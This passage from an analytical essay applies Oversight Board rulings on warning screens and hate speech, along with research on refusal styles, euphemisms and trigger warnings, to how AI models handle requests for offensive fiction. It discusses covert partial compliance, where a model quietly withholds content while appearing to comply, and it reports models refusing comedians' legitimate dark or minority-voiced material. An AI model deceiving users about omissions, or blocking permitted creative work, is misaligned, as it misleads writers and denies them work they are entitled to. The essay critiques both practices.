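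The majority accepted that someone might still reuse footage behind a warning screen as propaganda, but thought Meta could look for such reuse and remove it. General Comment 34 leaves open how well a milder measure has to work. The majority seems to have thought it can work less well than removal if the company has another way to deal with the remaining risk. This condition is a problem for AI developers because they usually don't know where a user has pasted a poem, whereas Meta can keep watching footage that stays on its platform.

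The Oversight Board (2022) agreed with Meta's decision to restore, behind a warning screen, a video from Sudan of a person who had been beaten and left in the street. The caption urged people not to trust the military. In *Video after Nigeria church attack* (2023), the Board overturned a removal and asked for a "disturbing content" screen. In a case about a video of sexual harassment in India, the majority preferred a screen and an age limit because these made viewers less likely to identify the victim. The minority thought the remaining risk to her justified removing the video.

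The Board has sometimes objected to restrictions that Meta applies along with a screen. When it reviewed two videos from the war between Israel and Hamas, one showing hostages and the other injured people, it approved of the screens but objected that Meta had also stopped recommending the videos, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta In India, Brazil* describes a later ruling on harassment videos filmed on buses, in which the Board objected again and wanted Meta to separate warnings from limits on recommendation so that campaigners could still reach an audience. In the Moscow case, though, the majority relied partly on those same limits to stop the footage from going viral. Anyone citing the Board's preference for screens therefore needs to specify whether they mean the warning, the age limit or the reduced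 reach.

All these screens covered pictures of real events. The Board probably preferred screens for them because much of the harm comes from seeing such a picture unprepared, which a person can avoid by not clicking. Hateful posts mostly do harm by influencing other people. A Black teenager who declines to open a racist video is still affected if her classmates open it and believe it.

Meta's rules may also explain part of the pattern. They provide for screens over graphic images but require hate speech to be removed. The Board can depart from those rules on human rights grounds, as it did in the Moscow case, but a screen is a less obvious choice when the relevant rule does not offer one.

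### Hateful posts that a screen would not fix

In December 2020, a Facebook user in the Netherlands posted a video of a small child meeting Sinterklaas (the Dutch St Nicholas) and two adults dressed as his companion Zwarte Piet (Black Pete). The adults had painted their faces black and wore Afro wigs. Facebook removed the video under its rule against blackface, and the Oversight Board upheld the removal.

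The majority thought that if such posts accumulated on Facebook, they would help create a degrading and discriminatory environment for Black people, though it did not argue that this video would lead anyone to attack someone. The Oversight Board also noted reports that some Black children felt unsafe at home during the festival and were afraid to go to school. The majority believed labels and warning screens would not have protected adequately against the cumulative effect of such posts. The minority saw too little evidence connecting the video to the harm its removal was meant to reduce.

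The Oversight Board later applied this reasoning in *Knin cartoon*, decided in June 2022. The case concerned a re-voiced version of Disney's Pied Piper cartoon, set in the Croatian city of Knin instead of Hamelin. Rats persecute the townspeople because they want a "pure rat country", until a piper leads the rats away into a tractor and the townspeople live happily ever after. The film never mentions Serbs, but viewers understood that the rats represented them, because Croatian forces had retaken Knin in 1995 in a military operation that drove out ethnic Serbs, some of whom fled on tractors.

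A Facebook page with over 50,000 followers posted the cartoon, where it drew more than 380,000 views and 397 complaints. About 40 Croatian-speaking reviewers each decided that it complied with Meta's rules, apparently because they were looking for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Meta reversed this position only after the Board took an interest in the case. The Board found that the cartoon dehumanised Serbs and celebrated their violent expulsion. It then rejected labels and warning screens in a single sentence that referred back to its Zwarte Piet decision.

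*Knin cartoon* is probably the closest of these cases to a request for offensive satire. Experts the Board consulted said the site whose name appeared on the video had already featured in Croatian debates about satire and free speech. ARTICLE 19 treats artistic form as a reason to restrict a work less, but the Board counted it against this video because it thought a cartoon was especially engaging. Politer narration would not have helped, because the insult is in the plot, which is about getting rid of Serbs.

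The Board did not expect the cartoon to cause imminent harm, which it regards as necessary before a state may restrict speech as incitement. It still held that Meta could remove the cartoon, because a company's responsibilities differ from those of a state that imposes criminal or civil penalties. A developer that follows the Board's practice as a whole, and not only its preference for mild measures, can therefore refuse some hateful material that no state could punish.

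The ruling is weaker on whether labels work. The Board cited no evidence about how viewers respond to them, and it did not consider whether a note about the events of 1995 might have changed how people took the joke. The 2025 paper acknowledges that cumulative harm is a contested idea and that Board members have often split over it. *Zwarte Piet* and *Knin cartoon* therefore show that the Board doubts screens can deal with hateful posts, but not that the doubt is correct.

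### Slurs, including reclaimed ones

The Board has also upheld removals over a single word. In 2021, a Facebook user argued in a public group that poverty, homelessness and landlessness had increased among black South Africans since 1994. The Board upheld Meta's decision to remove the whole post because it contained a slur that the Board considered degrading and harmful in South Africa. In *Knin cartoon*, the Board cited this case as authority that Meta may prohibit some discriminatory expression even if it does not incite anyone.

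In another case, a user posted a slur against Azerbaijanis during an armed conflict. A majority of the Oversight Board found removal necessary and proportionate because dehumanising slurs can silence other users and contribute to violence, especially in wartime. The minority thought Facebook should have considered alternatives to removal.

Meta received a finished post with a slur in it and could only leave it up or take it down. A model asked to write such a post could make the whole argument about land and poverty without the slur. For a user who cares about the argument, this is much less restrictive than the removal the Board allowed. The user loses more if the slur belongs to a character whose way of talking is the point of the scene.

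The Oversight Board reached a different result when a user posted Arabic slurs to reclaim them. It called the removal a clear error because Meta's rules made an exception for this kind of use, and it added that removal was not the least intrusive instrument. Since the Board found the post permissible, it had no need to replace removal with a milder measure. A developer that bans a list of words would make the same error with a gay poet who wants to use those words about himself.

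### Labels on videos made with AI

In recent rulings on AI-made videos, the Board has also distinguished harm that a notice can address from harm that it can't. In June 2025, a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of badly damaged buildings in Haifa, Israel, as if it were live footage of the war with Iran. The Indian Express' *AI deepfakes during war* (2026) reported that the Board wanted Meta to give the video a "High Risk AI" label. For an altered video of President Biden, the Board likewise considered labels a less intrusive way to prevent deception than removal or demotion. It also worried that deleting such videos can feed accusations of a cover-up.

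In September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove two other AI-made videos. One faked statements by a local politician in Britain, and the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) gives hate speech against refugees as the reason for removing it. The other manipulated a young Muslim campaigner's likeness to bully her.

A label can correct a viewer who thinks that Haifa is in ruins. It does much less about the contempt for refugees in the politician's video, because a viewer can know that the video is artificial and still enjoy the contempt. Offensive fiction is closer to the politician's video, because readers already know that the story is invented and a label saying so adds little.

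### A war poem behind a screen

One of the Board's cases involved a poem, a removal and a warning screen. In April 2022, a Facebook user in Latvia posted a photograph of a body lying in a street in Bucha, a Ukrainian city that Russian forces had occupied. Writing in Russian, the user compared the Russian army to the Nazis and warned that Ukrainians would now want revenge. The post ended with lines from "Kill him!", a Second World War poem by the Soviet poet Konstantin Simonov, including "kill at least one of them as soon as you can".

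Meta removed the post as hate speech. At the end of May, after the Board had selected the case, Meta decided the removal was a mistake and restored the post. Three weeks later it put a warning screen over the photograph. The screen did not cover the poem, so the case is not an example of the Board considering a screen over words.

In *Russian poem* (2022), the Oversight Board found that removing the post had been unnecessary, and a majority found the warning screen unnecessary too. The photograph showed no blood or wounds, so it did not meet Meta's internal criteria for a violent death. The majority said the screen "inhibits freedom of expression". The minority would have kept the screen out of respect for the dead and because images of death can affect many users. Meta took the screen off after the ruling.

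This is good evidence that the Board regards a warning screen as a restriction that needs its own justification. The decision is more useful on this point than *Macatė*, the European case about warning labels on a book of fairy tales, because the Board applied Article 19 to a company.

The Board thought Meta was unrealistic to argue that the poem's lines merely urged violence against Nazis, since the user plainly meant readers to think of Russian soldiers. But it read the whole post as a warning about cycles of revenge, in which the poem described a state of mind without recommending it. Anyone could copy the lines "Kill him! Kill him! Kill!" and use them as a slogan, but the Board still allowed them because of what the user had written around them.

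This ruling helps a writer who supplies her own context. If a playwright sends a model two acts about a soldier's widow and asks for the poem the widow recites at the funeral, the model can take the two acts into account and write a frightening poem. *Russian poem* helps much less if someone asks for a frightening poem about killing a current enemy and gives no context. The Board also considered how many other people were discussing Bucha at the time, which made one more post less likely to add to the violence.

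The Board also recommended that Meta look into letting adults choose whether warning screens cover graphic material. Meta declined, arguing that people's tolerance changes with the situation, for example when they are scrolling beside their family, and that someone who turned off every screen might see kinds of material they had not anticipated. That objection has less force for a writing tool. A crime novelist who tells a model to omit content notes knows roughly what the text will contain because she requested it.

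### How far the practice carries over to models

A warning screen leaves the post as its author made it and lets each viewer decide whether to look. Only some of a model's less restrictive alternatives to refusal work this way.

| Response by a model | Closest measure in the Board's cases | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Added framing, outside the text | A warning screen or a label | The first reader has asked for the text |
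| Added framing, inside the text | None | The model changes the work |
| Softened slur | None | The model changes the work |
| Non-extractable passage | None | The model changes the work |
| Partial compliance | A screen over the photograph but not the poem | A reader can lift the screen, but cannot recover a passage that the model never wrote |
| Refusal | Removal | The author of a removed post may still have a copy; a refused user has no text |

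A developer can also set an age limit, similar to the one on Meta's warning screens. The model could imitate the click-through by telling the user that the scene will contain racial slurs and asking whether to go ahead. This requires only a short reply from the user and doesn't change the work, but it is pointless if the user has just asked for the slurs.

Meta did not rewrite anyone's post in any of these cases, so the Board did not have to decide whether a company may do so. Someone who wants models to soften slurs can cite the general principle that milder measures come first, but not the Board's preference for warning screens. The Board would probably be uneasy about a platform that kept a user's argument but quietly changed its wording. Softening is easier to defend in a chat than on Facebook because the user can ask for another draft.

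Warning screens protect people who have not chosen to see something. In the Moscow case, the majority wanted to keep the footage from vulnerable or impressionable users who had not looked for it. A private chat usually has no such person, so a warning there does little until the user shows the text to others. But without an unwilling audience, there is also much less reason to restrict the text.

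The argument from *Zwarte Piet* and *Knin cartoon* is also weaker for drafts. In those cases, the Board worried that posts would accumulate on a platform where the people they demeaned would see them. Drafts can accumulate in that way only if they are published, though a platform may then miss them, as when 40 reviewers passed the Knin cartoon.

A platform also has more context than a model does. The Board knew who had posted the Knin cartoon, how many people had seen it and what they had commented. If a user asked a model for a funny Pied Piper story set in Knin, with a tractor at the end, the model would have only that request. Recognizing the problem would require knowledge of the Serbs' flight from Knin in 1995, and even then the request wouldn't show whether the user wanted to mock Serbs or write about a village that does. Unlike Meta's reviewers, though, the model could reply with a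 question before writing anything. If the user explained that a nationalist uncle tells the story at a christening and his Serbian daughter-in-law walks out, the model could write that scene.

The Board's insistence on telling people what has happened is the part of its practice that carries over most easily to creative requests. In the Nigerian case, it recommended that Meta tell Instagram users when it puts a warning screen on their posts and which policy it has applied. After ruling on the slur against Azerbaijanis, it recommended that Facebook always tell users the specific rule they had broken. Facebook had told that user only that the post was hate speech, so the user could have wrongly believed that the company disliked the opinion. The Board's recommendations therefore support open partial compliance over covert partial compliance, which leaves a writer even less informed than that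 user was.

### A ruling that would settle the point

An appeal could show whether the Board's preference for screens extends to text. If a user posted a short story on Facebook in which a racist landlord narrates his day, slurs included, and Meta removed it, the Board would have to choose between removal, a screen over the text and leaving the story alone. Choosing the screen would give supporters of lesser measures a precedent about hateful fiction instead of photographs. The case for refusal would be stronger if the Board upheld the removal despite the story's obvious irony. The Board's Charter, as quoted by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, makes earlier decisions "highly persuasive" in later cases with similar facts.

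That ruling would still concern a finished post. To decide whether the same reasoning applies to a request, the Board would have to review how a model responded when someone asked it to write the landlord's story. Such a case is conceivable because Meta has its own AI models. But the appeals in these cases came from people who had posted something or reported someone else's post, and a refusal produces no post to appeal. Meta might have to extend the Board's powers or ask it for a policy advisory opinion, which is general guidance on a question that Meta chooses. The Board's 2026 study of language models did not decide a case.

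The most useful opinion would compare the possible responses to one request. The Board could say whether Meta's model should write the landlord's story in full, put a note above it, mask the slurs, break up his speeches or decline, and what evidence Meta would need for each. It should also address whether the model may make such changes without the writer's consent, which the warning-screen cases leave open. The opinion would not bind other developers, but any that has promised to respect human rights would need a reason for ignoring it.

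## What each lesser measure costs the writer and whether it protects others

To justify a milder response than refusal, a developer needs to know what the writer loses and whether the measure makes anyone else safer. Researchers have studied both questions, though mostly for other purposes. They have asked people how satisfied they were with a chatbot's answers, measured how volunteers' skin reacted to swear words, and counted how many people clicked through a warning to see an unpleasant photograph. The results are useful, but the Article 19(3) test is about other people's rights, and sparing a reader distress does not necessarily protect those rights.

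### Comedians whose drafts came back already edited

*A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Ten attended at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online. Each spent about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion.

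Several comedians could not get the models to write sexual material, dark humour or offensive jokes. One, whose act has dark moments, said the model seemed to treat the request as a sign of suicidal intent and stopped helping. Others objected that the filters blocked material before they could judge it. A comedian normally writes the tasteless version first, then decides whether it is cruel, stale or worth keeping. One participant wanted performers to set the filters themselves.

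Minority comedians seem to have lost more than others. One asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion, while a request for a monologue from a white man's perspective was accepted. Another found that the model removed the gay language from material for a show about who decides what is acceptable. A third had to find other ways to say "white supremacy". Developers restrict offensive material largely to protect minorities, so a measure that stops minority writers from describing their own lives is poorly suited to that aim.

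The models averaged 54.6 on a standard index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. The filters may explain only part of that score. The comedians also blamed the training data and the models' lack of lived experience, and nobody tried an unfiltered model for comparison. Mirowski and colleagues had predicted complaints about censorship and raised the subject in the discussions. The models were also far weaker than today's. The workshops are good evidence of what writers notice when a model edits for them, but they don't reliably show how often it still happens.

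### Partial compliance and satisfied users

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States to rate different ways of turning down a request. Each participant used four chatbots, one for each category of concern: offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot two questions, and the researchers assigned a harmless motive to one and a malicious motive to the other. GPT-4o had written the answers in advance, and participants scored each answer on seven-point scales, which produced 3,840 rated responses.

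There were five types of response. A direct refusal declined without giving a reason, an explained refusal gave a reason, and a redirection declined but offered something related. Partial compliance gave general information without useful specifics, and full compliance answered the question.

Full compliance had the highest average satisfaction score, about 5.5 out of 7. The table shows how far the scores for the other responses were from that.

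| Response | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Apparent transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −3.08 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.79 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.42 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

On all four scales, partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal. Zheng and colleagues call it the best refusal strategy and suggest that developers base their guardrails on it.

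The participants in the study were rating covert partial compliance. The researchers defined partial compliance as a response that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and they told GPT-4o not to mention that it was holding anything back. A developer therefore can't conclude from the study that a model should write most of an offensive story and leave out the worst part. The scores show that people are happier with a response that looks like an answer, but not that the response respected anyone's rights. The researchers also did not measure whether any of the responses prevented harm.

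Participants rated covert withholding as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons. No participant saw both the full and the partial answer to the same question, so they could not know what was missing, and a well-hidden omission will therefore score well for transparency.

The motive that the researchers assigned also made almost no difference to satisfaction. Participants preferred full compliance even when playing somebody malicious. If a harasser and a comedy writer would give an answer the same score, a developer cannot use that score to decide whether the harasser should have received the answer.

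The requests in the study were also fairly different from fiction writing. In the offensive-language category, participants asked for classic jokes, well-known memes, intense film dialogue, hip hop lyrics or examples of satire. A vague answer does more harm to a playwright, whose scene will be bad if the villain is vague, than to someone asking about satire, who still learns something about it.

### Telling the writer what is missing

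Suppose a novelist is writing about a village school in northern India in the 1970s. A schoolmaster makes Kishan, a Dalit boy whose caste the other villagers treat as untouchable, sweep the classroom while he lectures the class on why such boys cannot learn. The novelist asks for the whole lecture, caste slurs included. The developer's rules do not let the model write a hateful speech that somebody could post online unchanged.

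With open partial compliance, the writer gets the broom, the benches and the giggling, and a note that the model has left out the lecture. If the partial compliance is covert, the model reduces the lecture to a few vague remarks about people knowing their place, and she may think the scene is finished.

The model doesn't write the lecture in either version, so both keep it out of circulation as well as a refusal would. If the lecture is the only dangerous part and the scene works without it, open partial compliance protects others as well as refusal does and restricts the novelist less, so refusing the whole scene fails the necessity test.

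Hiding the omission would be justified only if secrecy protected somebody. It might do so for a request about poisons, because a would-be poisoner may not notice that a step is missing. But a propagandist can easily tell whether a speech is rousing, and he already knows what he asked for, so a notice of the omission would not help him decide what to ask for next. Secrecy protects no one in this case, so disclosing the omission is the less intrusive of two equally protective measures.

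Covert withholding is also hard to reconcile with the legality condition, which requires a public and predictable rule. A developer could claim to meet that requirement by publishing a rule that its model may weaken hateful speeches without notice. The novelist still would not know whether the model had applied the rule to her page, so she could not rephrase her request to stay within it, or complain that the model had misread a novel about caste as an attack on Dalits. Once she knew about the rule, she would also have to wonder whether the model had deliberately weakened every flat scene it gave her.

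It is unclear how much goodwill a developer would lose by being open about withholding content. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the closest response to open partial compliance was redirection, which openly declined the request and offered something else. Redirection reduced satisfaction nearly twice as much as covert withholding did, but it also gave people less of what they had asked for, so the scores don't show how much of the difference came from declining openly.

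The researchers also tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial compliance lowest. Zheng and colleagues see this as a mismatch between training and what users want. The finding is partly good for creative writing, because the nine models rarely withheld text while appearing to comply. However, those models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

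### Softened slurs

Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce (2011), in *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity*, tested whether a euphemism has less emotional force than the word it replaces, even when everybody knows what the euphemism means. They measured the electrical activity of the skin, which changes with emotional arousal, in 24 volunteers aged 18 to 26. The volunteers read aloud two strong swear words, their euphemisms ("F-word" and "C-word"), the neutral words "glue" and "drum", and their euphemisms ("G-word" and "D-word").

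The swear words produced a larger reaction than their euphemisms. The neutral words and their euphemisms did not differ in this way, so the effect did not come simply from saying a letter followed by "word". Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce think people learn to associate the sound of a swear word with emotion, so changing the sound weakens the reaction even if the meaning stays the same.

This finding is the best argument for softening a slur, because it suggests that a word's form can affect people apart from its meaning. But the volunteers were saying swear words, not slurs, and most people encounter a slur in a story by reading it. Nobody measured how members of a targeted group felt, and a brief change in skin activity is far less serious than an injury to anyone's rights.

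The researchers had also told the volunteers what each euphemism stood for, but readers of a novel may not have that help. An English reader can fill in "d—n", but a reader in Leeds or Toronto who sees the first letter of a Hindi caste slur followed by dashes will probably have no idea what the schoolmaster said, so for that reader the mask removes the word altogether. A Dalit reader would recognise the slur at once, so the mask mainly hides the insult from people it was not aimed at.

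Even with the slurs softened, the master still tells thirty children that Kishan's caste makes him unteachable. Research on photographs suggests that changing the surface of upsetting material may achieve little if its subject stays the same. Facebook lets its content moderators blur disturbing images or turn them grey. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* describes two studies in which neither change meaningfully reduced the harm to viewers' mood, even when viewers chose the modification themselves. Earlier research found that greyscaling improved moderators' mood and that stylised surgical images were less repulsive, so the question is unsettled for pictures and even more so for words.

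The finding about euphemisms applies fairly well to a teacher who wants to read the schoolroom chapter aloud to a class of fifteen-year-olds. She would have to say the slurs herself, much as the volunteers did, and might skip the chapter unless the words were softened. Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce argue that euphemisms let people discuss subjects they would otherwise avoid. A model could therefore offer the novelist a second version for classrooms. The offer restricts nothing, because her original stays as she wrote it.

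When the model softens slurs without being asked, the novelist loses part of the master's character, and in return some readers may be slightly less shocked. The developer would have to explain how that shock affects somebody's health or rights, which will be hard to do for an adult who has chosen to read a novel about caste.

### Tying a hateful speech to its scene

A writer who wants a passage to be non-extractable has several techniques available, and all of them are older than language models. The schoolmaster's lecture, written straight through, would say that people of Kishan's caste have always swept, that their blood suits them to sweeping, and that teaching them is a waste of a desk. Anybody could copy that and post it. A bound version might begin like this:

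> "His father swept this floor," the master said. "And his father before him. Lift your feet, Mohan, he can't get under." Mohan lifted his feet. "So what would he want with fractions?" Nobody answered. Before the bell, Kishan had worked the sum from the blackboard with one finger in the dust by the door. He had got it right, and now he swept it up with the rest of the dust.

**Interruption** separates the master's premise from his conclusion. The passage about Mohan's feet comes between the claim about Kishan's family and the question about fractions, so anyone who copies the speech has to cut that passage out.

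**Point of view** keeps the reader close to Kishan. The master talks about "he" and "his father", so a line copied out of the story is about one boy with a broom and makes no general claim about a caste. The narrator could also let Kishan hear only part of the lecture over the noise of sweeping, so that the rest is never written.

A **reply** makes one character's lines depend on another's. If Kishan's sister calls from the window that he got the sum right, the master has to answer her, and his answer makes little sense without her line.

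**Consequence** means showing what the speech does or that it is wrong. The sum in the dust does both, because it proves the master mistaken and is then swept away.

Interruption and point of view do the most to hinder copying because they change the hateful words themselves. Consequence has more effect on how a reader judges the master, but it often comes after the speech, where anyone can cut it off. If a model only adds a sad ending to a complete lecture, the lecture can still be extracted.

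Slurs are hard to bind in this way. The master could call Kishan by a caste slur in every line, and each slur would still insult people when copied on its own, because it needs no surrounding argument. The technique works against speeches, slogans and theories because they need several sentences in the right order.

The simplest way to check a bound passage is still to copy out the hateful lines, but a determined user can now undo the binding with little patience by pasting the scene into another model and asking for the master's views as a single speech. A model willing to do this would probably also write him a speech from scratch, so the novelist's scene would have given him very little. Binding is therefore most useful against people who copy whatever takes the least effort.

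As with the sheriff's speech, how much the novelist loses depends on the chapter. The change may improve a chapter about Kishan, but a chapter about how an educated man persuades thirty children needs the whole lecture.

The technique also disadvantages writers as a group. If a popular model breaks up every bigot's speech with household business and uses details of the setting to prove him wrong, readers will learn to recognise the pattern. Mirowski and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models trained to follow instructions make co-written work less varied, and six of the comedians in their study called the output bland or generic. A model that binds speeches automatically would add another repeated pattern. It would do better to propose the bound version, explain why, and vary the technique with the story.

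### Content notes and warning screens

Psychologists have studied warnings far more than any other lesser measure. Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet combined the results of 12 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023). Most of the studies included both people who had experienced trauma and people who reported none. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* sets out four findings:

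- Across five studies, people who had read a warning were more anxious before they saw the material.
- Across nine studies, the warning made no difference to how distressed, frightened or anxious they felt afterwards.
- Across five studies, people viewed the material about as often with a warning as without one.
- Across three studies, a warning did not affect how well people understood written material.

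According to the abstract, the findings on whether warnings lead people to avoid the material are mixed, because in some circumstances a warning made people more likely to engage with it.

Studies of warning screens have had similar results. In *A nervous wait* (2023), 263 people in the United States spent five minutes on a mock Instagram feed where a blurred screen covered each unpleasant photograph, which they could uncover or skip. On average they uncovered 70.7% of the screened photographs they came to, and just over half uncovered every one. In two further experiments, people who saw the screens became more anxious, and the screens did not soften their reaction to the photographs.

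Earlier researchers had mostly asked about a single picture, so Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024) tested a series of screens in *To look or not to look*. They concluded that the screens did not deter vulnerable people.

The Independent's *New research exposes the problem with trigger warnings* reports that Bridgland and two colleagues have since tracked 261 people aged 17 to 25 in everyday life, and that almost 90% of those who came across a warning looked at the material anyway. People with a history of trauma or symptoms of post-traumatic stress were no more likely to avoid it. Bridgland suspects that a vague warning makes people curious. In Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), she says that warnings may not be overtly harmful but may not help in the way people assume.

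Social media users quoted in *Understanding the Perceptions of Trigger Warning and Content Warning on Social Media* (2025) described the same temptation, saying that a blurred picture with recognisable shapes could make them want to see the rest. A warning in the caption did little to help three interviewees, because they were already looking at the picture. A warning above a chapter is harder to miss because the reader comes to it first.

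Warnings still have some use despite these averages. In the Instagram experiment, people left nearly three in ten of the unpleasant photographs covered, and someone who doesn't want to see a corpse will be glad of the screen. But the people who left some pictures covered ended the session about as anxious as those who uncovered them all. The main benefit may be having the choice, which has value even if it doesn't improve anyone's mood.

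The studies also suggest that a specific note is better than a generic one. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2025) tested screens with a short description of the picture they covered. Most people still uncovered the picture, but the description did not make them feel worse about the screen or the picture. The note "This chapter contains caste slurs and a teacher humiliating a child" should therefore be no more upsetting than "Sensitive content", and it gives the reader far more information.

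The researchers mostly measured how upset people became, and warnings had almost no effect on that. A reader who agrees with the schoolmaster's lecture is not upset by it, but he is the one who might treat a Dalit colleague worse the next day. A warning about distress does not protect that colleague. The studies therefore provide little evidence on whether warnings prevent harm to others, the danger that usually motivates a developer to restrict hateful text.

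A note that the novelist can delete places very little burden on her, and the comprehension studies suggest that it won't confuse her readers. The European Court of Human Rights did not consider the label on Macatė's fairy tales a small burden, but parents were choosing that book for their children, while the study participants were choosing for themselves. A developer could reasonably have its model offer the novelist a specific note, but it has no good evidence for forcing one on her.

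### Replies inside the story

The model could also add framing inside the story, for example by having a second teacher walk in and tell the master that he is wrong, even though the novelist didn't ask for this. This burdens the novelist much more than a note does. Having a colleague speak up for Kishan changes the school she is portraying, and the chapter may depend on everyone staying silent.

Evidence from American television casts doubt on how much such a reply would achieve. The 1970s sitcom *All in the Family* made fun of the bigotry of Archie Bunker, the head of the household. In 1974, the psychologists Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach published a study of a group of teenagers and a group of adults. According to an essay that Longreads excerpted, both bigoted and unbigoted viewers found the show funny, but most of the bigoted ones did not see it as satire. They sided with Archie, thought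 he won the arguments, and saw nothing wrong with his slurs.

The result suggests that an inserted rebuttal will mainly please readers who already disagreed with the master, though it does not show that the programme made anybody more prejudiced. The sitcom's writers had professional actors, a studio audience and several seasons to make their point, so a model that gives a second teacher one paragraph of rebuttal is unlikely to do better with the same sort of viewer.

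The finding also applies to binding a speech. A bigoted reader may finish the schoolroom scene thinking that the master was right about fractions and Kishan was lucky with one sum. Binding makes the lecture harder to lift out and use elsewhere, but a developer should not claim that it changes how such a reader understands the scene.

### Comparing the measures

The evidence for each measure answers a different question, so any ranking has to be rough.

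| Measure | What the writer loses | Who is better protected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open partial compliance | The passage left out, which she can write herself | The same people as under refusal, if the danger lies in that passage | Follows from the passage not existing; users' reaction to the notice is unclear |
| Covert partial compliance | The passage, and the knowledge that it is missing | Nobody beyond those whom the open version protects | Zheng and colleagues measured satisfaction, not harm |
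| Softened slur | The character's way of talking, and sometimes the word's meaning | Perhaps readers who would feel a jolt | Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce tested 24 people on two swear words |
| Non-extractable passage | An unbroken speech | Possibly the group the speech attacks, if copying is the danger | Anyone can inspect the text, but a second model may undo the binding |
| Framing outside the text | A line she can delete | The few readers who act on the warning | Many experiments, mostly on distress, with little or no benefit |
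| Framing inside the text | Control of the plot | Doubtful | One study of a sitcom's viewers, about a work its own writers designed as satire |

Open partial compliance has the strongest case as a replacement for refusal, because nobody can copy a passage that the model did not write. A non-extractable passage may restrict the novelist less, since she gets at least some of the speech, but a developer cannot fully verify that it protects others. Experiments have tested softened slurs and content notes, but only for their effect on readers' feelings, so the results give almost no reason to use either measure against propaganda.

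A better experiment would test all the measures on the same requests. Researchers could collect 60 requests for offensive scenes, songs and jokes from working writers, with the surrounding pages. One model would answer each request in full, with each lesser measure, and with a refusal. The open and covert versions of partial compliance should be identical except for the notice, so that any difference in results comes from the notice.

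Each writer would receive one version of her own request, chosen at random, and have two hours to turn it into something she would publish. Editors who did not know which version she had received would judge the result. The researchers would then tell the writers in the covert group what the model had left out and ask them to look at their work again. If many of them wanted to change it, their earlier satisfaction would have been a poor guide to what they had lost when the model withheld material without telling them.

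A separate group would try to misuse the text by turning a version of a scene into a leaflet or a caption within 20 minutes. Half of them could use a second model. The people who got the refusal would start with nothing but could search online, as a real propagandist could. An ethics committee is unlikely to let participants produce effective racist leaflets, so this part would need hatred of an invented people, such as the river folk in a fantasy novel. That would make the test less realistic, because river folk have no history of persecution for a leaflet to exploit. Dalit readers and members of other groups that the original scenes demean could still assess the full scenes and say which changes mattered to them.

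A final group, the landlords, would read the leaflets without knowing where they came from, then decide whether to rent a house to a river family. The researchers would have to decide beforehand how much worse than refusal a milder measure could perform and still count as achieving the aim, which General Comment 34 does not specify. If leaflets from the bound scenes turned no more landlords against the family than leaflets compiled from an online search, refusing the scene would have protected nobody. If people with a second model could rebuild the full speech in two minutes, and it turned landlords against the family, the developer would have broken up the novelist's scene without protecting anyone.

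## What developers' rules say and what models do

A measure short of refusal does a novelist little good if a model uses it for her scene one day and refuses the same scene the next. A developer that prefers graduated responses has to write them into its rules, train a model to follow them, and check that it does. Published rules already contain parts of such a system, but in the best recent test, models were inconsistent even when choosing only between writing something and refusing.

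### OpenAI's rule on hateful content

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in the Model Spec, which it revises often and describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reprinted the rule on hateful content from the February 2025 version. Under that rule, the model must not produce hateful content that targets protected groups, including slurs, insults and any demeaning language. It may still refer to or depict such content in "critical, analytical, or otherwise educational contexts" if it does not endorse or legitimise the hatred.

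The exception doesn't mention fiction. It probably covers the segregationist sheriff's speech from 1963, since a novel about voter intimidation is critical of the sheriff. It is harder to say whether it covers a novel narrated by a charming racist whom nobody contradicts, because readers have to supply the criticism themselves. It almost certainly doesn't cover a comedian's nasty limerick about a protected group.

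This rule sorts content into allowed and forbidden. It is not a least-intrusive-measure test, because it includes no step for checking whether something short of a refusal would protect the group. It may also encourage framing that nobody requested, such as a disapproving bystander, because it requires models to put hatred in a critical context.

OpenAI's more general commitments are closer to Article 19(3). In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company promised freedom to create "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails to reduce the risk of real harm. A developer that took this literally would have to identify the harm before restricting a story. But the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and a company's own reputation is not one of the aims listed in Article 19(3).

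### Fixed rules and defaults that a writer can change

The October 2025 Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. No user or outside developer can override "root" rules, which are at the top, while context alone can override "guidelines", which are at the bottom. For example, a model that usually avoids swearing can swear when someone asks for a realistic pirate, even if they don't ask for swearing.

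A rule's level matters to a writer because it affects whether explaining her work can change what the model does. If a developer made masking slurs a guideline, the model would stop masking them once the novelist explained that her character was a sheriff in 1963, but if it were a root rule, the model would mask them whatever she said.

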